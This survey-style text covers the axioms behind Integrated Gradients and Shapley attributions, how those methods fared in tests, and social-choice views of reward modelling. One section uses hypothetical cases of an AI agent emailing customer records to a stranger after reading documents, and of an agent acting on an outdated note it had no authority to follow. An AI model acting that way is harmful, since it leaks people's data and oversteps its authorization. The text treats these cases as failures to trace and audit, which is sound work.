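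Sundararajan and colleagues stated a uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients. They began with *path methods*, which add up gradients along a path, straight or not, from the baseline to the input. Citing Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing, they claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, show that Friedman's theorem does not apply. It assumes that a project's total cost never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attribution methods must be able to give negative scores.

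That freedom admits methods that Friedman's setting excludes. His theorem yields averages of *monotone* paths, along which no feature reverses direction. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), a non-monotone path could raise x₁, raise x₂, lower x₁, lower x₂, and then raise x₁ again, followed by x₂. This path gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, and the method satisfies the other three axioms, but x₁'s score is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output.

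Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no score may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baselines towards their actual values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with dummy, linearity and completeness are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, which include both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value.

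*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) refutes the other half of the original argument, that symmetry leaves only the straight line. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so a method for two features could follow the straight line in those cases and otherwise change x₁ before x₂. On the min example it would give (0, 1), the reverse of the Integrated Gradients result, without violating symmetry. Lerma and Lucas use a curved path for their own counterexample. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line.

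They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is 0 almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients would give it a score of 0 when completeness requires 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness under stricter conditions that cover common networks, provided that the gradient exists almost everywhere along the path. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) doesn't exist on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so Integrated Gradients is undefined there.

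Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repair the uniqueness claim with other axioms:

| Methods compared | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
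| All methods with a baseline, on smooth functions | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, on smooth functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity |

*Affine scale invariance* requires that changing a feature's units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusting the model to match leaves the scores the same. This extends symmetry's constraint on the path to inputs whose features have different values. For example, changing the units of x₂ can turn the input (1, 3) into (1, 1), where symmetry requires a straight path. The path to (1, 3) must then be a stretched copy of that line, which is also straight.

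But averaging over orders also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Only the restriction to a single path excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate that restriction on the grounds that a single path takes less computation, which has nothing to do with whether the scores are right.

The remaining characterizations use axioms about the scores themselves to exclude the Shapley value. *Proportionality* requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Proportionality makes sense when investors put money into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model, whose features may be age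 and blood pressure.

*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the output is at least as sensitive to one feature as to another everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first feature's score per unit of change must be at least as high as the second's. The rule for products of powers divides credit among features in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times the score of x₂, while the Shapley value gives them equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive, but they doubt that any single attribution method is best, and treat these axioms as a guide to when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

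Although the flawed theorem has been refuted, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still cites it as proof that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function.

### Choosing a baseline and a path

The repaired theorems hold for any baseline and do not help in choosing one. In the min example, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with (0, 3) makes both methods give (1, 0), because x₂ no longer changes. With the baseline (1, 0), both give (0, 1). So the choice of baseline can reverse the explanation even when the two methods agree.

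Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and has an output near 0. All three baselines in the min example have an output of exactly 0, so the advice about outputs doesn't help choose between them. For images, they say that a black picture and random noise both convey no signal, but they prefer black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges. However, Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores 0, even if the model recognizes a blackbird by its black feathers. Some researchers therefore average over black and white baselines, or over images from the training data, but they still have to choose what to average over.

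Shapley values that use a baseline have the same problem. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes a baseline of all zeros as standard practice. When developers have rescaled each feature to average zero, this baseline is the average case, so a feature with an average value gets no credit.

The freedom to choose a baseline is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal using a baseline with the applicant's age, so that the explanation attributes the refusal only to things the applicant could change.

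Researchers also vary the path, for example to avoid regions where the gradient is noisy. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* proposes a curved path and argues that it preserves symmetry for the networks it considers. When the path depends on the model, linearity can fail because the sum of two models may have a different path from either one.

### Deciding what a missing feature means

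Shapley's theorem starts from a game in which v(S) is given for every group of players. A model is not a game. It needs a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what it would output if some were missing. There are three common answers:

- Fill the gaps with baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Baseline Shapley.
- Fill them with values drawn at random from the data, regardless of the features already present, and average the outputs.
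- Average the output over the cases in the data that match the features already present. This is the conditional version, and the popular method SHAP originally took this form.

The conditional version gives the same results as random filling when the features are independent, but can differ sharply when they aren't. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that outputs y² and ignores its other feature, x. Nearly all the data points (x, y) are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and the case to explain is a very rare (5, 5). The average output is 2.5 and the output for this case is 25, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features. Either x = 5 or y = 5 is enough to identify the rare case, so the conditional version gives each feature 11.25, while the other two versions give x nothing.

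They found the same effect in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional version also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. If tiny measurement errors made every value in the data unique, all ten features would get identical scores, because any one of them would identify the patient.

The same uniqueness theorem can justify each of these methods, and the published abstract of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* concludes that this makes the theorem "inapplicable". The theorem does apply to each game separately, but it doesn't determine which game to use. An error in the preprint shows how easily the game can change. For min(x₁, x₂) with input (5, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2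 each. The printed scores are correct for a different game, in which a missing feature is left out of the minimum instead of being set to 0.

After deciding how to treat missing features, an analyst must still choose which features count as players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that including a copy of one feature can change the values of the others. Suppose features A and B are worth 6 each alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 4 each. If the analyst also counts C, an exact copy of B, the conditional version of the Shapley value gives A about 3.3 and B and C about 2.3 each, so A loses credit even though C adds no information.

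The analyst must also choose which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the choice between explaining a model's probability, its log-odds or its yes-or-no decision can change which feature is most important, and even whether a feature counts for or against the result.

### Disputes over additivity and dummy

Kumar and colleagues also object to additivity, because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning when the games are models. They quote a game theory textbook that describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Their example is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is missing, the expected output is 0, so the Shapley value divides the output equally, whatever the size of each feature. With features of 0.1 and 50, the output is 5 and each gets 2.5. The complaint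 also applies to Integrated Gradients, which gives the same result with a zero baseline. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since doubling either feature doubles the output.

Defenders of additivity point to models that are sums. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue that its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions. Kumar and colleagues concede part of this, because without additivity a rule could give equal scores to all the relevant features of a linear model, even if one had a far larger effect than another.

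Another defence of the Shapley value is that its derivation doesn't need additivity. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives it from efficiency, a dummy-like condition, and restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. Consistency means, roughly, that a feature's score must not fall if its contribution to every group stays the same or grows. This answers the charge that the Shapley value depends on a mathematical convenience, though critics can still ask why a good explanation must be consistent. The symmetry condition is necessary. The paper that introduced SHAP claimed otherwise, but Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a counterexample, a rule that adds the features in one fixed order.

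In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) question a different axiom, efficiency, which they call "additivity." They study a feature's importance across a whole population instead of in one prediction, and see no reason why importances should add up to a total when features interact. In the min example, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so one could reasonably say that each has an importance of 1. This position is coherent, but so is Sundararajan and Najmi's. They address a different question, how to divide the whole difference between two outputs, and regard efficiency as part of that problem's definition.

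The dummy axiom seems harder to dispute, but it applies to the game, not the model. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider perfectly correlated features. Suppose there are ten, each with variance 1, and the outcome is the sum of nine of them. Together they explain a variance of 81, and the Shapley value gives each feature 8.1, including the unused one. (The formula printed in the paper would give that feature 100, more than the total.) This satisfies the axiom because the unused feature predicts the outcome as well as any other, so it is not a dummy in this game. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, point out that when v measures predictive power, a feature gets 0 only if it is independent of the outcome and of all the other features. They would give 0 to any feature that adds no information once the others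 are known.

One reply, from Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game*, is that SHAP credits unused features because of how it sets up the game. Filling in missing features without regard to the others guarantees that an unused feature gets 0, but it also means running the model on impossible inputs. If the third feature is always the product of the other two, filling it in at random breaks that relation, and the scores then depend on how the model behaves on inputs absent from its training data.

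Others defend giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and others on auditing models for indirect influence. If a lender's model doesn't use race but uses postcodes that closely track it, an auditor may want race to get a non-zero score. The same score would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose an axiom that removes the effect of correlation, but they call the correction a "Faustian bargain" because it too relies on estimates in regions with little data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that people don't always want this correction. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. An analyst who wants to know what each measurement adds should lower both scores to account for the overlap, but one who only wants good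 predictors has no reason to.

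## What attribution scores got wrong when they were tested

Suppose an AI agent reads documents A and B and then emails a customer's records to a stranger. Perhaps either document alone would have led it to do this, or perhaps it needed both. If 1 means that the agent sends the email and 0 means that it doesn't, the two possibilities look like this:

| Documents in the prompt | Either document suffices | Both documents are needed |
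|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, each document has a Shapley value of 1/2. If either document is enough on its own, the one added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. If both are needed, the one added last contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each document is first in one order and last in the other, so its average is 1/2. Any other method that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must give the same scores, because the documents are interchangeable and their shares have to add up to 1.

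Deleting document A prevents the email only if both documents are needed. The axioms describe a way to share credit for the email, and the scores are correct as shares, but an engineer can't tell from the scores whether deleting A would have prevented the email.

The missing information is the *interaction* between the documents, which is the output with both, minus the output with A alone, minus the output with B alone, plus the output with neither. It is −1 if either document suffices and +1 if both are needed. The Shapley value adds half of the interaction to the effect each document has alone, so it is 1/2 in both cases (1 − 1/2 in the first and 0 + 1/2 in the second).

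Developers of AI agents face both situations. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output to texts in its prompt, gives an example in which the model must combine two texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. *MeClear* (2026), which clears harmful items from an agent's memory, deals with redundant items. A developer who tested two redundant harmful memories one at a time would keep both.

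Some researchers prefer the even split to the results of deletion. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), on losses made by financial agents, counts it as an advantage that the Shapley value doesn't force a choice between two faults that were each sufficient to cause the loss. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a failure that needs two bad steps. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible and the effects add up to 2. Shah calls this double-counting and says the steps really share responsibility. That is reasonable for assigning blame. For prevention, the total of 2 is not an error, because correcting either step would have been enough.

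Deleting one item can also miss a real danger. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a customer authorized two bags, but an outdated note said four. The small model Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the authorization, and two again when they also removed the note. Deleting only the note would presumably have changed nothing. If so, that deletion would have missed the model's dependence on the note, which the Shapley value reveals by giving the note a score of 1/2 for the choice of four bags.

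### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that attribution scores can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input. The set-up is a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores for one input, such as a loan application, and must choose between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature changes slightly. One hypothesis might be that raising the applicant's income raises the output, and the other that it lowers the output. The user may choose by any rule, including one that involves chance.

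*Specificity* is the probability that the rule picks the first hypothesis when it is true. *Sensitivity* is the probability that it picks the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A user who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%, which add up to 100%. The theorem says that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule can achieve a higher sum. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. (Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.)

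The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave as either hypothesis says within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Linear models don't, and for them the scores do reveal the model's behaviour.

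The proof relies on completeness. If a model has only one feature, completeness makes its score equal to the output at the actual value minus the output at the baseline, so the score doesn't depend on the slope at the actual value. With a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, a model that outputs x gets a score of 1. So does a model whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such a pair for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding functions of the other features leaves the score unchanged.

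The plain gradient is not complete, but for small enough changes it distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that hardly does. Completeness ties the score to a baseline that may be far from the input, which makes the score less informative about how the model behaves near the input.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that are both complete and linear. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the two-document example, where each document is either present or absent, but that example shows a similar problem.

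### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case result would matter little if the models that produce it were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with n at least 2 and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs between a quarter and half of the time.

Their proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline values average 0. If n = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the sign is wrong 31% of the time. If the baseline is always 0.8, which also meets their stated conditions, the sign is wrong only 2% of the time. So even very simple models can produce frequent errors, but the error rate depends heavily on the baseline.

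Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments that don't depend on that calculation. They used eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds, picked 20 test examples and asked whether the output rises when a given feature goes up or when it goes down, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by running the network on 20 copies of the example, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

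Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better. These included the gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method performed near chance.

The image result is weaker evidence against attribution scores than the results for tables. Each feature in the image test was a single pixel, and people rarely need to know what one pixel does. A test on larger regions might turn out differently. With tables, people do ask which entry on a form they should change.

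### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. Their experiments show that this can take little compute. The correct answers took 20 runs per feature, or 200 for a table with ten features. Their SHAP estimates for tables combined 500 subsets of features with 100 background examples, or 50,000 runs for each example explained.

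The number of inputs an auditor must test grows quickly when features may matter only in combination. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising ten features by up to 5% each can change the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random inputs would reveal such a change more than 90% of the time. That estimate is too optimistic if the output changes only when all ten features are near the top of their range, because the chance of finding the change is then about 0.2%.

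A grid with three evenly spaced values per feature works better here, because every point in the range is within 1% of a tested one, so the auditor cannot miss the change. This takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The question about two documents takes only four prompts, repeated as needed if the agent's behaviour varies.

Stating the task also helps with an objection from Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the output. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant, but it can have a larger Shapley value, in absolute terms, than a relevant one. Their example is a decision tree with four features, but two are enough if the output can be any number. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and when x₁ = 0 it outputs 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the input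 (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. But if missing features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley value is 0 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂.

Those scores correctly describe averages. Learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5, while learning that x₁ = 1 lowers or raises it by equal amounts, depending on whether x₂ is already known. Someone who wants to know what guarantees the output should instead fix x₁ and vary x₂.

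### Randomizing weights and removing inputs

Researchers tested attribution methods well before this theorem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the attribution picture changed. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of the network should change too. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture, much as a program that traces edges would.

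This check can expose a bad method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain at about the same time. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in each image of a dataset with an uninformative value, trained a new network on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity can't explain a fall in accuracy. Several popular methods were no better than random choice at finding important pixels.

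However, the scores describe the original network, not the new one. If the original relied on one of two redundant pixels, the new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays the same, which makes a correct attribution look worthless.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to removal tests more generally. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two sensors. One reads X₂, which is interference unrelated to Y, and the other reads X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two readings and recovers Y exactly. Removing X₂ makes its predictions worse, so methods that give X₂ credit do better on a removal test. Haufe and colleagues consider this credit misleading, because a scientist might conclude that X₂ by itself carries information about Y. But an engineer deciding which sensors to keep would want X₂ to get credit.

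### Tests on language models

Removal tests remain common for language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that adding a new technique to five existing methods improved the result in all 40 tests on question answering. The tests changed parts of the input in order of their scores and measured how the model responded. The 40 results are far from independent, because the tests used two models of 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two closely related metrics. The technique's developers also chose the metrics, and Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can make their own method look faithful by choosing a favourable metric.

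A metric can favour an attribution method for reasons unrelated to the method's accuracy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines two metrics that partly hide the input according to the attribution scores. Methods with different average scores leave different amounts of information visible, so one can do better merely because less of the input is hidden from the model. The paper proposes comparing methods at the same level of retained information.

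Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, intervened inside GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and strengthened 116 of these features one at a time while the model read film reviews. They then measured how far each change shifted the model's next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful".

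SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well about which features mattered, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But each method's scores had a correlation below 0.3 with the size of the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they predict what an intervention will do.

None of the three methods reliably predicted the direction of the effects either, but part of this failure comes from how the scores average out. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed the scores for a separate classifier trained on the features. When that classifier is linear, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average value. Averaged over many reviews, this score is about 0 whatever the weight is. The weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Some of the mismatch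 may also come from differences between the classifier and the language model, since the interventions acted on the language model.

Liao and colleagues ran a test closer to practical use, on 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action. They first removed one piece of valid evidence from the prompt. They then also removed all the evidence that pointed to a different action and that the agent had no authority to act on. The second step changed the action in 24.6% of 12,120 comparisons across four models.

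A measure based on Shapley interactions scored 0.81 at predicting which actions would change, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler measure, the size of the effect on the model's support for the original action, scored 0.85, and combining the two gave 0.87. The Shapley measure was informative, but the simpler one was the better choice for anyone using only one.

### Rankings that change after retraining

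Scores can describe each model correctly and still fail to give a stable answer. Caraker and colleagues study features that carry much of the same information, such as a borrower's income and the ratio of their debt to their income. They want a ranking of features by overall importance to have three properties:

- *Faithful*: the ranking matches the scores of the model it describes.
- *Stable*: it stays the same when developers retrain the model from a different random seed.
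- *Complete*: it puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.)

No ranking can be faithful, complete and stable. Retraining may produce one good model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A faithful and complete ranking has to put income first for one and the ratio first for the other, so it is not stable. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

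Their remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when the average doesn't clearly separate two features. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the scores are for. A lender explaining a refusal should describe the model that made the decision, and the explanation should change if a different model relies on different features. A tie averaged over 25 models could hide the actual reason for the refusal. For a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general, a tie is more useful than an order that depends on the random seed.

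Retraining also changes attributions for individual predictions. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions from networks trained with different seeds. The study cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect more agreement, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and equally accurate networks can compute different ones.

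### Whether one attribution can be correct

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which attribution is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Bilodeau and colleagues think a clearly stated task can settle which one is correct. Haufe and colleagues also want researchers to define the problem first, and they describe axioms such as sensitivity as useful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation.

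The survey is right when the task is only to divide something. Suppose a company wants to pay the two writers whose documents, A and B, contributed to an agent's useful answer. If either document would have sufficed, an even split seems fair, but so might paying only the writer who published first. No experiment can determine the proper shares, so the writers can only argue about principles, which axioms make precise.

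Bilodeau and colleagues are right when the scores are supposed to predict something that an experiment could show. Whether deleting A would have stopped the agent's email is a fact about the agent, and a preference for symmetry doesn't change it. The engineer still has to specify the change, since deleting a document may have a different effect from replacing it with a harmless one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this choice in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Choosing that set takes judgement, and Haufe and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove that a formal problem matches what its users wanted to know.

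Some factual questions would take too many tests to answer by brute force. If an agent has read 30 documents, for example, there are more than a billion combinations of them to test. An engineer can use attribution scores to decide which deletions to try first, as long as they then run the deletions. They should delete high-scoring documents together as well as one at a time, because when two documents are redundant, deleting only one will seem to have no effect.

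## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Suppose ten annotators compare two chatbot answers and seven prefer the first. If one answer is right, and each annotator independently picks it 70% of the time, the other three are probably mistaken. Assuming both answers were equally likely to be right beforehand, the first is now about 97% likely to be right. But if the annotators are choosing between a formal tone and a friendly one, the three who disagree just have a different preference, and asking a thousand more people would only measure more precisely how many share it.

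Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the method should depend on why people disagree. Statistical estimation suits judgements that are noisy estimates of one truth. When people disagree because their values or priorities differ, there is no truth to recover, and Ge and colleagues think axioms may be the better guide. Standard reward modelling assumes there is one truth, because the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula treats disagreement as noise.

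Which case applies is partly an empirical question. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent and picking at random, or two camps may hold strong and opposite views. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases. Repeating the question can help, because indifferent people will change their answer about half the time and people with firm views rarely will. The 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is what we would expect if everyone had a settled preference and reported it correctly 80% of the time. That is a lot of noise, but some of the annotators may also really disagree.

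Some disagreement comes from the way developers collect the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators were told to choose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained on both parts isn't given the instruction each annotator had. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one, and the range helped them find responses where the two goals conflict.

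### Arrow's theorem

May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies its axioms when there are two options. With three or more, majority preferences can be circular. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this is not just a problem with majority rule. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, lists the theorem's four conditions:

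- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a collective ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose preferences always decide the result.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they place a third option.

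When there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all four.

The proof is short for three voters if the rule must also satisfy anonymity and neutrality, which together are stronger than non-dictatorship. In the circular example, the three options are in exactly the same position, so they must all tie. A and B therefore tie even though two people prefer A and one prefers B. By independence and neutrality, every two-to-one split between any two options must then be a tie.

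Now suppose two people rank A-B-C and the third ranks C-A-B. The group splits two to one on A against C and on B against C, so both pairs tie. A and B must therefore tie with each other, but all three people prefer A to B, so the tie violates Pareto optimality.

Collecting preferences from a random sample of people does not avoid the problem. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, proves similar impossibility theorems for rules that use only such a sample.

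### The Borda count

A popular way to live with Arrow's theorem is to give up independence. The Borda count does this by giving an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option. Suppose three people rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A:

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins, although A beats B by three votes to two. If C is removed, A wins.

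Arrow's axiom concerns a fixed list of options, but the Borda count violates it in that case too. If the two people who prefer B move C to last place (B-A-C), A gets 8 points and wins, while B still gets 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Maskin thinks the independence axiom is too strong. Someone who ranks C between B and A probably prefers B to A by a wider margin than someone who ranks B directly above A, and a good rule should be able to use that information. Maskin therefore weakens the axiom so that the result for two options may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker axiom together with several mild ones, including versions of May's three. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan,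 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits the effect of small changes in preferences.

However, a different weakening of independence leads to a different rule. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines one with five widely satisfied axioms and arrives at Split Cycle, which follows the majority unless majority preferences run in a circle. Split Cycle picks A in the five-person example. Both uniqueness theorems are sound, so someone choosing between A and B has to decide which weakening is more reasonable.

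### Reward models as Borda counts

Developers who train a reward model are also choosing a voting rule, even if they don't mean to. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry-Luce training ranks responses by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

The proof relies on the fact that training settles where each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. If the predicted rate were lower, raising the response's score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so responses with higher actual win rates get higher scores. These win rates are the Borda counts on another scale. In the example, each option takes part in ten comparisons, and A wins 6, B wins 7 and C wins 2.

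If C's score is set to 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. No set of scores can match all three comparisons exactly. B scores higher than A because B beats C unanimously, while A beats C only three to two.

A small change to the data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority label before training because they regard the minority votes as noise. Training then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first.

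Because of this link to voting, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of the three people who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's total falls to 5 and A wins with 6.

### Near-duplicate answers

Everyone in the example ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Adding C to the list puts B ahead of A without giving people a meaningful new choice.

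Maskin's argument about strength of preference doesn't work well for paraphrases. C will fall between B and A for anyone who prefers B to A, even slightly. Maskin assumes that the options are interchangeable to the designer of the rule, which is reasonable for someone who writes election rules before knowing the candidates. But a developer can read the responses and see that two of them are nearly the same.

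Near-duplicates are common in training data because a chatbot asked the same question many times tends to repeat itself in slightly different words. Even exact copies can change how other responses rank. Suppose 60% of people prefer Y to X, 70% prefer X to Z, and 55% prefer Y to Z. Y's average win rate is 57.5% and X's is 55%, so Y ranks first. If the developers add a copy of Z, X's average rises to 60% and Y's falls to 56.7%. X now ranks first because it does better than Y against Z, which counts twice.

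Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the complaint into an axiom. If developers add a near-copy of an existing response, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of the existing responses should hardly change. Standard training violates this axiom. Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted version that satisfies it by giving less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Two copies of Z therefore split the weight of a single copy, and Y stays ahead of X. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

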